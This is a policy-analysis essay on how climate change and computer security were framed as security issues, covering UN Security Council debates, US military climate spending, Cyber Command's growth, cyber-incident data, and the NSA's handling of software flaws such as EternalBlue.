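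In *Climate change at the United Nations security council*, Maertens and Trombetta (2023) cover events up to the veto. They conclude that the security language produced no exceptional measures and that diplomats fitted climate change into the Council's existing work, discussing it mostly in connection with peacekeeping and conflicts in poorer countries. In *The UN Security Council at a Turning Point*, Scartozzi (2021) wanted diplomats to do more of this and to use less dramatic language. He gave the example of Boris Johnson, who asked the Council to imagine a young man whose home turns to desert, who ends up in a camp and falls prey to extremists. Scartozzi objected that violence always has several causes and that people often adapt to a harsher climate by cooperating.

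Climatization describes the record better than securitization does, but three of Maertens's four signs of climatization mostly involve people talking. Changes in what UN missions do matter more, and there is some evidence of them. In 2021 the deputy head of the mission in South Sudan described efforts to calm disputes between herders and farmers in places where floods and drought were raising the risk of conflict. By January 2026 climate featured in the work of 11 missions, according to the Planetary Security Initiative's *Climate, Peace and Security in the UN Security Council* (2026), a set of extracts from a Danish policy brief.

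The security framing came with very little money. The Council has no dedicated budget for climate security (Moe 2024, *From silos to synergies*), and the countries it worries about attracted little money from elsewhere. In November 2025 the head of the UN Environment Programme told the Council that people in countries with severe conflicts had received $2 each in climate finance between 2014 and 2021, compared with $162 in more stable countries (United Nations, *Highlighting Rapidly Growing Links between Climate and Conflict*). Donors avoid war zones because projects there often fail, and describing a country as a place where climate and conflict meet may even remind them of that risk.

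### The American military and the change of government

The Clinton administration was the first to link climate and security in official American documents, according to *Climate and Security* (de Souza, 2021). The idea gained military backing in April 2007, the month of the first Security Council debate on climate. CNA, a research organization that works largely for the US Navy, had asked eleven retired admirals and generals to assess the danger, and they called climate change a "threat multiplier", meaning that it makes existing instability worse. Diplomats soon adopted the phrase, which describes a risk in Corry's sense despite the word "threat".

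Congress told the Pentagon to plan for climate change. The 2010 Quadrennial Defense Review, a statement of military strategy, called climate change an accelerant of instability and conflict. The review also cited an intelligence judgement that rising seas had already put more than thirty American bases at greater risk. The security argument did less to cut emissions. Retired officers supported a bill to cap them, which passed the House of Representatives in 2009 but died in the Senate the next year.

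Joe Biden went further than any earlier president in treating climate change as a security issue. An executive order in his first weeks put climate at the centre of foreign policy and national security, and required climate risk assessments from the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. The Pentagon requested about $3 billion for climate for 2023 and about $5 billion for 2024, when it made up about 0.6 percent of the total budget request. The largest share was for protecting bases from storms and floods and cutting their energy use.

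Civilian climate spending was far larger than the Pentagon's. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 offered about $370 billion over ten years for clean energy and climate, mostly as tax credits, according to estimates at the time. Per year, that is about seven times the Pentagon's 2024 climate request, although a forecast and a request are not strictly comparable. The act's sponsors mentioned "energy security" but mainly promised lower bills and new jobs. No Republican voted for it, so the security framing did not win over the other party on the most important climate vote.

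The security framing helped a little during Donald Trump's first term. In 2017 Trump revoked Barack Obama's instructions on climate and national security, and his National Security Strategy left climate change out of its list of threats. But that same year 46 House Republicans joined the Democrats to keep a passage in the defence bill that called climate change a direct threat to national security. Few of them would have voted to cap emissions. The passage required only a report on the dangers to bases and military operations.

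The security label gave climate policy almost no protection in 2025. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office. In March the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told the armed forces to end their climate programmes, and the intelligence agencies left climate change out of their annual threat assessment for the first time in over a decade. At the Security Council in November, the American delegate wanted the UN to go "back to basics". The Danish brief advised supporters to give up on a general resolution for now, and suggested that in some settings they speak of floods and droughts rather than "climate change".

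Civilian programmes were cut too. In July 2025 Congress ended the tax credits for electric cars and shortened those for wind and solar power, but it largely kept others, including those for nuclear power and batteries. Revoking Biden's security order took only a signature, while undoing the credits took months of bargaining among legislators whose districts had factories that depended on them. A programme's legal form and the people who profit from it seem to protect it better than the way its supporters describe it.

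The military work most likely to last is work that can be justified without citing climate change. Hegseth's order still allowed the services to protect bases against extreme weather. After Hurricane Michael wrecked Tyndall Air Force Base in Florida in 2018, during Trump's first term, Congress did not need a climate security argument to pay for rebuilding it. The reconstruction has cost about $5 billion, as much as the Pentagon's whole climate request for 2024.

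### Does a security frame persuade the public?

Supporters of the security argument hoped it would reach people who distrust environmentalists. Myers, Nisbet, Maibach and Leiserowitz tested this in *A public health frame arouses hopeful emotions about climate change* (2012). In December 2010 they gave 1,127 Americans one of three news articles, presenting climate change as a danger to the environment, public health or national security. The health article was the most likely to produce hope and other feelings that go with support for action. The security article may have backfired among people who doubted or dismissed climate change, by making them angry.

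Those were the readers it was meant to win over. But the study measured feelings, not votes or willingness to pay. It also split readers into six groups by their views on climate, leaving an average of about sixty people for each combination of group and article. The anger is therefore a reason for caution, not an established effect.

In *Simple reframing unlikely to boost public support for climate policy* (2016), Bernauer and McGrath ran two survey experiments with 1,675 people in all, replacing the usual talk of climate risks with arguments about jobs and innovation, stronger communities or better health. None of these reliably raised support. They did not test a security frame, but if arguments about jobs and health don't change people's views, a paragraph about unstable foreign countries probably won't either. Neither experiment can rule out that years of statements by generals have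 more influence than one article, or that the security argument works on legislators, as it did on those 46 Republicans.

### Climate on the five measures

The security framing brought a few billion dollars a year into American defence budgets, mainly for the military's own property, and almost nothing to the UN. Much larger sums for climate came through civilian laws. The best evidence that the framing led to action is some sturdier military bases and a handful of advisers in UN missions. No government is known to have cut its emissions because it declared them a security threat.

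Secrecy around climate change barely increased. American intelligence agencies classified their first major assessment of climate change in 2008 but published the one that Biden ordered. The Security Council's informal meetings on climate were open to the public, and the UN put several of them online.

The security framing had a small effect on research. From 2009 the Pentagon's Minerva programme, which funds social science, paid for work on climate and political stability in Africa, and the dispute over climate and war drew in many scholars who might have studied something else. The funding depended on the Pentagon, which in March 2025 cancelled 91 social science studies, including some on the effects of climate change.

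Deudney had feared that security language would bring in the military, but civilians stayed in control. Soldiers never took over energy policy or the climate negotiations, and the military's own climate programmes ended when a civilian minister told it to stop them. Civilians have kept a share of the authority even where the security framing is gaining ground again. Britain announced a Climate Security Taskforce in the summer of 2026, which the climate and defence ministries chair together, according to *Climate Security* (Brown and Brubaker 2026).

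## How did computer security become a military matter?

Computer security began as the work of keeping data private and machines running, and faults were as much a concern as attackers. In 1991 the Computer Science and Telecommunications Board, an American scientific advisory body, defined the field to include office procedures, buildings and staff as well as software. But in its report, which Hansen and Nissenbaum treat as one of the first to use the term "cyber security", the board also warned that terrorists might soon be able to do more damage with a keyboard than with a bomb.

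Computer security was always partly military. The Pentagon's research agency had paid for the early internet, and after a student's program jammed thousands of computers in 1988, the agency funded the first computer emergency response team, at Carnegie Mellon University. Over the next thirty years, the armed forces went from funding computer security to running their own operations on other countries' networks in peacetime.

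### From Mongol riders to the power grid

Arquilla and Ronfeldt (1993), two analysts at RAND, a research organization with close ties to the Pentagon, popularized the word "cyberwar" in *Cyberwar Is Coming!*. They used it for fighting in which the side that knows more wins. Their model was the Mongol army of the thirteenth century, which was usually outnumbered but had riders who kept distant commanders informed within days. They wanted armies to disrupt an enemy's communications and to organize themselves as networks instead of hierarchies. They thought this might work even with simple technology, and that it could let the United States manage with a smaller military after the Cold War. They used "netwar" for mostly non-military struggles over what a whole society believes. "Cyberwar" later came to suggest hackers cutting off electricity, which was not mainly what either term described in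 1993.

That meaning owes more to a commission that Bill Clinton set up in 1996 under Robert Marsh, a retired Air Force general. The President's Commission on Critical Infrastructure Protection's *Critical Foundations* (1997) reported no evidence of an impending attack that could cripple the country's power, banking or transport. But it found that many people had the means to attempt one, and concluded that Americans must view these systems "through a national security lens". Private companies owned most of the networks, so the commission proposed mild remedies: clearing houses for sharing information, a council of chief executives, public education and more research. In Corry's terms, the report described a risk, though some of its language, such as its mention of dynamite, was more alarming. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructures*, Clinton responded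 in May 1998 with a directive that made protecting infrastructure from deliberate attack a national goal. He gave most of the work to civilian departments and the FBI.

In February 1998, while the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq, someone broke into a series of Defense Department computers, and officials suspected the Iraqi government. Investigators traced the intrusions to two teenagers in California and a young Israeli who had coached them, but the intrusions had still exposed real weaknesses. In December the Pentagon set up its first task force for defending its networks, a forerunner of Cyber Command.

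Newspapers called the 2007 cyberattacks on Estonia the first war in cyberspace. In April that year, the Estonian government moved a Soviet war memorial out of the centre of Tallinn, and one person died in the protests that followed. Hackers flooded the websites of the president, parliament, news media and the two largest banks with traffic until they stopped working. Estonian officials blamed Russia and tried to persuade NATO that this was a military attack, which would have triggered Article 5, the alliance's promise of mutual defence. They failed, according to Hansen and Nissenbaum, partly because nobody could trace the attack to the Russian government and partly because closing a bank's website for an hour is hard to present as war. NATO did send experts, adopt a cyber defence policy and support a research centre in Tallinn, accepting that its members' civilian networks were partly its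 responsibility.

### A command, then a doctrine

In 2008 American officials discovered foreign malware on classified military networks. It had arrived on a flash drive that somebody plugged into a laptop in the Middle East. In June 2009 the defence secretary, Robert Gates, ordered the creation of Cyber Command, which merged two existing task forces in May 2010. Its first commander, General Keith Alexander, already ran the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications. Every commander since has also led the agency, under an arrangement that U.S. Cyber Command's *Our History* calls "dual-hat".

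Officials played down the creation of U.S. Cyber Command, telling reporters that it was "not an expansion of DOD's mission", according to the U.S. Air Force's *Gates establishes U.S. Cyber Command, names first commander*. The Department of Defense's *U.S. Cyber Command Fact Sheet* (2010) describes the command's mission as defending specified military networks and preparing to conduct operations when ordered. That mission did not include a general duty to protect banks or power companies.

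US Cyber Command's authority grew after 2017, when Donald Trump ordered its promotion from a branch of Strategic Command to a full combatant command, whose commander answers directly to the defence secretary. The promotion took effect in May 2018. That August, Trump replaced an Obama directive under which several departments had reviewed proposed cyber attacks. The new policy let the defence secretary approve many of them alone.

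Within weeks, the Department of Defense's *DoD Cyber Strategy 2018 Summary* (2018) committed the military to a new doctrine, "defend forward", which meant disrupting hostile activity at its source, including activity that fell short of armed conflict. The public summary didn't define the phrase, but Lawfare, a legal publication, inferred that it plainly meant acting outside American networks. In an early operation, Cyber Command attacked the Internet Research Agency, a Russian propaganda firm, to keep it from interfering in the 2018 midterm elections.

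According to the Department of Defense's *DOD's Cyber Strategy of Past Year Outlined Before Congress*, a defence official told Congress that the strategy "normalizes" the department's work in cyberspace. The department's *2023 DOD Cyber Strategy Summary* (2023) reports a "significant number" of operations under the doctrine but gives no figure. Breaking into another country's computers in peacetime looks like the kind of exceptional measure the Copenhagen School had in mind, yet it became a standing task within a decade of the command's founding. This was militarization in the strict sense, because authority moved to the armed forces. Civilian leaders had ordered every step, but fewer civilians outside the Pentagon now had a say in particular operations.

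### Making an invisible danger believable

Few of the people who accepted these changes had experienced a serious cyberattack. Hansen and Nissenbaum describe three ways of arguing that help explain why they did. The most dramatic is hypersecuritization, which presents many disasters as a rapid chain. The scenario for a 1996 RAND exercise included looted banks, plane and train crashes, power failures at airbases, broken cash machines and a manipulated stock market. Nothing like this had happened, so speakers used Pearl Harbor as a precedent. Without a real precedent, such warnings are easy to dismiss as exaggerated, but ignoring them is dangerous because the imagined disaster is so large.

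Everyday security practices connect the danger to ordinary life. Someone whose credit card details have been stolen may find RAND's scenario of looted banks easier to believe. OnGuard Online, a US Federal Trade Commission website, warned people that sharing files could bring viruses or legal trouble. The national strategy of 2003 made each American responsible for securing their own part of cyberspace, and some FBI officials suggested licensing computer owners. Such advice also presents careless users as part of the threat, since attackers can use an unprotected computer without its owner noticing.

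Technification means presenting a problem as one that only technical experts can judge, which makes the choices involved seem free of politics. During the Estonian attacks, newspapers repeated technical claims that few readers could check, including one that the attackers had infected up to a quarter of the world's computers. Officials spoke of terrorism and hacking, and foreign coverage left out any grievances Estonia's Russian speakers may have had. Experts can also calm an audience. James Lewis, a technology specialist at a Washington think tank, said that anyone who thought Estonia had been brought to its knees should stop sniffing glue.

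### Would society collapse?

In the Mercatus Center paper *Beyond Cyber-Doom*, communication scholar Sean Lawson made a detailed case against cyber-disaster scenarios. He pointed out that the supposed attacker kept changing, from foreign spies in the 1980s to terrorists in the 1990s and hostile states early in George W. Bush's presidency. Terrorists returned after September 2001, and by 2003 the list included Saddam Hussein's Iraq. Lawson thinks the scenarios express an old fear of technology out of control, and that they encourage centralized, military policies where resilience and local initiative would work better.

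He drew on military history and the sociology of disasters. Between the world wars, air strategists predicted that bombing cities would break civilian morale and force governments to surrender. British and German cities then endured years of bombing without social collapse. Sociologists such as Enrico Quarantelli, who studied floods, earthquakes and explosions from the 1950s on, found that panic is rare and that neighbours do much of the early rescue work.

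Power cuts are the closest comparison. In August 2003, about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost electricity, partly because a software fault had disabled a utility's alarms. New York stayed calm, unlike in the 1977 blackout, when looters emptied shops and the police made more than 3,000 arrests. Even so, a later study estimated that the 2003 blackout caused about 90 extra deaths in the city. The research is good evidence against predictions that society would collapse, but it doesn't show that people could cope with a power cut lasting weeks.

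In 2010 Mike McConnell, a former intelligence chief working for a large defence contractor, wrote that the United States was fighting a cyber war and losing it. Thomas Rid, a political scientist then at King's College London, objected to the word "war" in *Cyber War Will Not Take Place*, a 2012 article that he expanded into a book. Drawing on Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war, he argued that an act of war must be at least potentially violent, be a means of forcing an enemy to do something, and serve a political purpose. Rid knew of no computer attack that met all three conditions. He classed political hacking as espionage, sabotage or subversion, all of which are older than computers. Stuxnet, the malware with which the United States and Israel reportedly wrecked Iranian centrifuges, was sabotage. Rid added that hacking may even make conflict less violent, since a saboteur no longer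 needs explosives.

John Stone, a colleague at King's, answered that war requires force but not necessarily deaths. The dispute is partly about the definition of war, but that definition matters for policy. If most political hacking is spying and sabotage, counter-intelligence and better software are the obvious remedies, and the case for having the military lead is weaker.

### Counting the attacks

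Bad data made the alarm worse. In 2017 the Defense Intelligence Agency shared the company Norse's live map of cyberattacks. Valeriano and Maness (2018) explain in *How We Stopped Worrying about Cyber Doom and Started Collecting Data* that the map mostly showed automated programs hitting decoy computers that Norse had set up.

The political scientists Valeriano and Maness have been building a better record of cyber incidents since 2010. They take pairs of states with a recent history of hostility and look for incidents that at least two credible sources attribute to a government. They wait a year before recording an incident, to give investigators time to establish who was responsible. The first full results, in *The dynamics of cyber conflict between rival antagonists, 2001–11* (Valeriano and Maness, 2014), covered 110 incidents. Only 20 of 126 rival pairs had used cyber operations against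 each other. According to *Cyber Spillover*, a Duck of Minerva blog post on the same data, only three of the 110 incidents had any connection to further international tensions.

Later versions cover more years and incidents. The 2018 article gives figures up to 2014, and the Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace* gives figures up to 2020.

| | 2000–2014 | 2000–2020 |
|---|---|---|
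| Incidents | 192 | 433 |
| Espionage | 51% | 61% |
| Disruption, such as blocking a website | 36% | 28% |
| Degradation, or damage to systems | 13% | 11% |
| Target changed its behaviour | about 5% | 2.8% |

The researchers also score severity from one to ten, where ten means mass deaths. Few incidents reached five or six, and none went higher. Level four covers wide intrusion into government or other critical networks. Incidents at that level more than doubled between the last two versions of the dataset, to 115, and rose from about a fifth of all incidents to more than a quarter. Some of the rise may be due to better searching, because the team rebuilt the dataset with help from US Army Cyber Command, among others.

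The count leaves out operations that remain secret, and the researchers can only assume that the known ones are typical. It also leaves out criminals, and a reviewer for H-Diplo/ISSF (2016) objected that a focus on rival states misses much of what shapes cyber conflict. EuRepoC's *Global Dataset of Cyber Incidents V.1.2* (2024), a European count not limited to rival states, lists 2,889 incidents from 2000 to May 2024. The narrower dataset is the right one for testing claims about war between states, but it can't measure the total harm.

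### The attacks that did come

Much of that harm came from criminals. In May 2021 a ransomware gang, which locks victims' files and demands payment, broke into Colonial Pipeline's computers. The company shut down a pipeline that carries nearly half of the fuel used on the American East Coast, and filling stations ran out of fuel. In 2024 another gang attacked a company that tests blood for London hospitals, and a hospital trust later found that the delay to a test result had contributed to a patient's death.

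Governments have also caused expensive damage. In 2017 Russian military hackers released NotPetya, a destructive program that spread from Ukrainian accounting software to companies around the world. The White House put the cost at about $10 billion. *Cyber Operations during the Russo-Ukrainian War*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that no Russian incident against Ukraine between 2000 and 2020 scored above five out of ten. The scale reserves its top scores for physical destruction and deaths, so a very costly attack looks moderate. The early warnings were right that serious attacks would come, but most of the attacks looked more like crime or vandalism than Pearl Harbor.

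People who gave those warnings can also argue that worse attacks failed because somebody listened. The absence of a disaster does not prove that they exaggerated the danger. On the evidence available at the time, McConnell exaggerated the threat when he claimed that a war was already under way, but Marsh's commission did not, since it said plainly that it saw no attack coming.

Attacks on poorly defended places give some idea of what the defences prevented elsewhere. In 2022 a ransomware gang crippled Costa Rica's tax and customs systems. The new president said the country was at war and declared a national emergency. Costa Rica has had no army since 1948, so its government treated hacking as an emergency without militarizing it. The disruption lasted months, but society did not collapse. A hostile state in wartime, however, might try to do much more damage than a gang seeking a ransom.

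### Ukraine and the wires

Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Western officials had braced for a "kill strike" such as a nationwide blackout, according to Route Fifty's *US should rethink current views of Russia’s cyber might, new report says* (2025). In the first hours, hackers disabled some 40,000 satellite modems in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, but there was no nationwide blackout. CSIS identified 47 Russian operations between late November 2021 and early May 2022. Documented intrusions rose by 75 percent while their average severity fell. Valeriano and Maness worked on the CSIS study and used their own scale, so it isn't independent confirmation of their earlier findings.

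*The Cyber Dimensions of the Russia-Ukraine War* (2023), from the European research group ECCRI, described Russian hackers' operations as unprecedented in scale and found that later reporting had weakened the early scepticism. This is compatible with the view that the hackers did little, because Russia could launch many attacks without changing much on the battlefield.

CSIS's *Cyber War and Ukraine* attributes the limited effect of Russia's cyberattacks mainly to Ukraine's defences, which were better than expected. Ukraine had warning from earlier Russian attacks, including one in 2015 that cut off power to about 225,000 customers for several hours. This supports the claim that preparation works, although Ukraine prepared with a great deal of foreign help and in response to real attacks rather than Pearl Harbor scenarios. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) warned against generalizing, since other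 countries may not get such help and other attackers may not fight as Russia does. Some of Russia's restraint also has a simpler explanation, which is that a commander who can hit a power station with a missile has less reason to spend months trying to hack it.

Hackers have done more serious damage since then. In December 2023 they knocked out Ukraine's largest mobile network for several days, affecting about 24 million subscribers. The next month an attack on a heating company in Lviv left some 600 apartment buildings without heat for nearly two days in freezing weather. In December 2025 hackers damaged control equipment at about thirty Polish wind and solar sites and attacked a large heating plant, but did not interrupt power or heat. The Tech for Humanity Lab (2026), which examined attacks on industrial controls in the war, judged that Russian government hackers were more technically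 skilled than pro-Russian volunteers but had uneven results, and that the volunteers were mostly opportunists with limited skills.

Chinese intrusions into American infrastructure are harder to assess. In February 2024 American agencies reported that Volt Typhoon, a group of Chinese state hackers, had kept access to some energy, water, transport and communications networks for at least five years. The agencies concluded that the group was preparing to disrupt these networks in a crisis, because many of its targets had little value for spying. A severity score based on harm done would rate the intrusions low until China used them to cause damage. The intrusions justify spending money to remove the hackers and to keep essential services running by hand, but they are weak evidence for the old scenarios of cascading collapse. AI tools that make skilled hacking easier could change that.

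### Who got the money?

The federal government began funding cyber security before any attack came close to the scenarios. In January 1999 Clinton asked for $1.46 billion to protect infrastructure and government computers in the following budget year. For 2019 the White House requested about $15 billion, with $8.5 billion for the Pentagon and $6.5 billion for civilian departments. For 2025 it requested $14.5 billion for the Pentagon's cyber activities and about $13 billion for civilian departments.

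Civilian agencies' budget requests for cybersecurity doubled in six years, while the Pentagon's rose by about 70 percent. This is surprising for a field that was being militarized, and it shows that the military can gain authority while civilian funding grows faster. The figures are rough, because officials changed what they counted from year to year and left out some secret programmes. Congress can also change the amounts requested. Much of the civilian growth followed the theft of data from federal agencies through SolarWinds software in 2020 and the Colonial Pipeline shutdown, so these events may explain it better than decades of warnings do.

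In its 2026 budget request, the Trump administration proposed shifting the balance of cyber spending back towards the military. It asked for $15.1 billion for the Pentagon's cyber activities and proposed cutting nearly $500 million from the main civilian cyber agency. A large part of the Pentagon's money goes to protecting its own networks, which does little for hospitals or water companies.

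## Did military and intelligence control make civilian computer networks safer?

Hospitals and water companies run much of the same software as foreign armies. An intelligence agency that finds a flaw in it can tell the manufacturer, which then sends its customers a patch. Or the agency can keep the flaw secret and use it to break into foreign computers, but that leaves everyone else who runs the software open to the same intrusion. In the United States, the National Security Agency (NSA) both spies on foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. In *Why the NSA Makes Us More Vulnerable to Cyberattacks*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier quotes Jack Goldsmith, a former Justice Department official, on this conflict: "Every offensive weapon is a (potential) chink in our defense".

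### The flaw the NSA kept

By about 2012 the NSA had found a flaw in Microsoft Windows and built a tool, EternalBlue, to exploit it. Some officials thought the flaw so dangerous that they discussed telling Microsoft, according to Washington Post reporting quoted in Techdirt's *NSA Was Concerned About Power Of Windows Exploit* (2017). But the tool produced a great deal of intelligence, and the agency used it for more than five years. The NSA told Microsoft about the flaw only after learning that a group called the Shadow Brokers had stolen the tool.

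Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017, and the Shadow Brokers published the tool in April. On 12 May, hackers working for North Korea used the tool in a ransomware program called WannaCry. It reached more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), before a private security researcher found a way to stop it that evening. In England it disrupted at least a third of the health service's trusts, which cancelled about 19,000 appointments. The health department estimated the cost at £92m, according to TechRadar's *WannaCry attack cost the NHS £92m* (2018). Worldwide, the damage probably came to about $4 billion.

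Russia's NotPetya used the same stolen tool on 27 June. *NotPetya* (Steinberg, Stepan and Neary, 2021) describes how the attack paralysed 17 of the 76 ports of the Danish shipping company Maersk. Maersk had to rebuild 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs, and could do so only because a power cut in Ghana had taken one office offline, which saved the last copy of some essential network data. The losses the paper lists for Maersk, FedEx, Merck and Mondelēz total a little over $1.7 billion. The White House estimated total losses at $10 billion, so its figure consists largely of losses that are harder to document, many of them in Ukraine, where about 80 percent of the affected systems were.

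Thomas Bossert, the White House's homeland security adviser, said the NSA was "not at all" at fault for WannaCry, according to CyberScoop's *White House defends NSA, thanks Microsoft, Facebook for countering North Korean hackers*. In *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online*, Microsoft president Brad Smith compared the theft of the NSA exploit used in the attack to someone stealing Tomahawk missiles from the American military. Microsoft had written the faulty code, so it had reason to blame others. But the comparison if anything understates the NSA's responsibility, because keeping a software flaw secret leaves a government's own computers vulnerable, while stockpiling missiles does not weaken its defences.

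Burton and Lain (2020), in *Desecuritising cybersecurity*, attribute WannaCry to leaving computer security to intelligence agencies since the 1990s. They write as if the NSA never told Microsoft about the flaw. It did, but its delay in doing so supports their argument. About 98 percent of the infected machines that the security company Kaspersky could observe ran Windows 7, for which a patch had existed for two months. If the NSA had reported the flaw in 2012, the owners of these machines would have had five years to install the patch, and WannaCry would probably have done little harm. It is less clear that an early report would have stopped NotPetya, which carried a second tool that let it spread to patched computers.

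### Who decides which flaws to report?

American officials have had a procedure for these decisions, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, since 2010. They kept it secret until 2014, when Bloomberg News reported that the NSA had known about Heartbleed, a serious flaw in software that protects web traffic. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the American spy agencies, denied this and revealed the process to show that the government normally reported such flaws. But the process had barely worked until then. Michael Daniel, Barack Obama's cyber security adviser, told the journalist Kim Zetter that the NSA had been reviewing its own discoveries without properly involving anyone else (*U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*).

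The board that runs the process includes the NSA, the CIA and Cyber Command, which can use secret flaws. It also includes departments such as Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security, which have more reason to get them fixed. An agency that finds a flaw recommends whether to report it, and the others have five days to respond. If they cannot agree, they vote. When the board decides to keep a flaw secret, it reconsiders a year later, or within a day of learning that criminals or foreign governments are using it.

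Members are supposed to ask how widely people use the software, how much harm a hostile hacker could do, how badly the government needs the intelligence, and how likely somebody else is to find the flaw. In a new charter published in November 2017, the White House also told them to consider the effects on companies and foreign partners, and made reporting a flaw the default unless the government had a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using it. According to Threatpost, the White House's cyber coordinator, Rob Joyce, argued that no other country had such a careful or transparent process. China does not have one, and since 2021 its rules have required software companies to report flaws to the government within 48 hours, usually before a patch exists.

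Researchers disagree about how often other people find the same flaws. Schneier and two Harvard colleagues examined more than 4,300 flaws and estimated that someone else finds 15 to 20 percent of them within a year. RAND researchers, using a much smaller set, put the figure below 6 percent. If those rates held steady for the five years that the NSA kept EternalBlue, the chance of rediscovery would be between a quarter and two thirds. The studies asked slightly different questions, and NSA staff told Schneier that their best flaws were of kinds unknown to outsiders. But even a flaw that nobody else could find can be stolen, as EternalBlue was. Schneier proposed a six-month limit on keeping flaws secret, with one extension in exceptional cases.

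For years, officials said they reported more than 90 percent of the flaws they reviewed, but they didn't give the number. The first count appeared in ODNI's one-page *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*. The government reported 39 flaws in the 2023 budget year, including ten that the board had kept secret in earlier years. If the 90 percent claim still held, the board would have kept only about four flaws that year, so the ten older ones had probably built up over several years. The percentage is also a poor measure of danger, since EternalBlue would count as one flaw among many. The agencies do not record how many of the flaws they report are ever patched.

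Exceptions to the process make the percentage even harder to interpret. Agencies need not submit a flaw that they bought under a non-disclosure agreement or received from a foreign government on similar terms. A seller who wants to keep selling a flaw can therefore keep it from the board by asking for such an agreement. Congress requires annual reports, but an aide to Senator Ron Wyden told Zetter that the public still does not know how often the agencies that attack networks outvote those that defend them. Civil liberties groups also objected that nobody on the board represents the public.

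A bill to write the process into law failed in 2017, so a president can still change nearly all of it. The critic Andi Wilson made this point in FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017). Jason Healey, a Columbia University researcher who has advised the government, warned Zetter that the second Trump administration might make secrecy the default. AI tools that find flaws quickly have since weakened the case for secrecy, because a flaw is less likely to stay known only to its first finder. In *After the Flood*, Healey and Daniel (2026) argue that the process must therefore change. In *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On*, Ofonagoro (2026) expects fewer unreported flaws to be left for spies.

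### A weakened standard

The NSA reportedly also tried to create flaws, which is more aggressive than keeping quiet about them. In September 2013 newspapers reported, using documents that former NSA contractor Edward Snowden had taken, that the agency was spending about $250 million a year to influence the design of commercial products so that it could read the data they protected. One apparent success was a standard from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian body in the Commerce Department whose encryption standards companies around the world adopt.

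The standard described a way of generating the random numbers that encryption depends on. The NSA had helped write it, and in 2007 two Microsoft researchers had pointed out that whoever chose certain values in it could have kept a secret key to the results. Isabel Skierka, in *Cybersecurity*, calls this a risky way to handle one's own national security, because criminals and other governments can use such weaknesses too. In 2015 the equipment maker Juniper discovered that intruders had altered its version of the generator, easily taking over a back door that the NSA presumably meant for itself. The change could have let them read the private traffic of Juniper's customers.

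NIST denied deliberately weakening the standard. Within days of the reports, it advised people to stop using the generator, and it dropped the generator the following year. In 2014 an outside panel told NIST to hire more cryptographers so that it could judge the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary. NIST had relied on the NSA partly because the agency had far more experts and the law required NIST to consult it.

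The distrust was still there in 2018, when the International Organization for Standardization dropped two encryption methods that the NSA had proposed, after experts from allied countries, including Germany and Japan, questioned the agency's motives. NIST regained more trust than the NSA did. It ran an open international competition for encryption methods that could withstand quantum computers and published the first standards in 2024, which large technology companies have adopted. But the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein still sued NIST for records of what the NSA had contributed. NIST can't make foreign companies use its standards, so without trust it could have lost most of its influence.

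### A civilian agency gains ground and loses staff

In November 2018 Congress created the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) from an office in the Department of Homeland Security. CISA does not spy, so a company that reports a break-in has less reason to fear what the government will do with the information. CISA can order civilian departments to fix their computers, but it can usually only advise companies.

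CISA's most useful product may be a public list, begun in 2021, of flaws that hackers are already exploiting. Civilian departments must fix newly listed flaws by a deadline, often two weeks, and many companies use the list to decide what to fix first. In 2023 the agency sent more than 1,200 warnings to organisations whose networks ransomware gangs had entered but whose files they had not yet locked. Nobody knows how many attacks the warnings prevented. A 2022 law requires companies running critical infrastructure to report serious incidents to CISA. CSC 2.0 (2024), the successor to a congressional commission on cyber policy, counts the law as an advance, but CISA later missed its October 2025 deadline for the rules that put it into effect.

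CISA also missed the theft of data through SolarWinds software in 2020, as did the NSA. A private company, FireEye, discovered it. The hackers worked partly through servers inside the United States, where the law restricts what the NSA may monitor. This was an argument for a stronger civilian agency, and Congress provided one for a few years.

CISA then lost political support. Donald Trump had dismissed its first director, Chris Krebs, in November 2020 for publicly contradicting his claims of election fraud, and many Republicans later accused the agency of censoring Americans in its work on false claims about elections. CISA shrank from about 3,400 employees at the start of 2025 to about 2,400 by early 2026. It stopped funding a centre that passed warnings to state and local governments. The administration also dissolved a board of outside experts that was investigating Chinese intrusions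 into American phone companies. It wanted to cut nearly $500 million from CISA's budget for 2026, but House appropriators proposed cutting about $135 million. The NSA also planned to cut up to 2,000 civilian jobs in 2025.

The cuts came as defenders were falling further behind. According to SecurityWeek, Verizon found in 2026 that organisations took a median of 43 days to fix flaws that hackers were known to be using, up from 32 the year before, and fully patched only 26 percent of them. The government's newest response is Gold Eagle, an AI-powered clearinghouse for software flaws. *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports experts' views that officials had promised too much, though the programme could help organisations decide what to repair first. Finding more flaws does little to help organisations, such as some hospitals, that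 already have more patches than their staff can install.

### One officer, two jobs

Supporters of having one officer lead both the NSA and Cyber Command say it speeds up decisions, because Cyber Command's attacks depend on access the NSA has already gained, and one person can decide whether to use it. Opponents think it gives that officer too much power and that one of the two organisations will always come second.

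Military, intelligence and civilian interests have conflicted. In 2008, before Cyber Command existed, military hackers shut down an extremist web forum that the CIA and Saudi intelligence had set up to watch its users. Commanders thought militants were using the forum to plan attacks on American troops in Iraq, while the CIA objected that it would lose a source. The operation also disrupted more than 300 servers elsewhere, including in Germany and Texas.

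In 2013, a review group that Obama appointed after the Snowden disclosures recommended that the NSA and Cyber Command have separate leaders. He declined, but favoured a separation by the end of his presidency. By then Congress had barred it until the Pentagon's leaders could certify that it would not harm Cyber Command. Officials in the first Trump administration tried to separate the roles in its last weeks, but gave up after members of Congress objected. A 2022 review led by Joseph Dunford, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, supported keeping a single leader.

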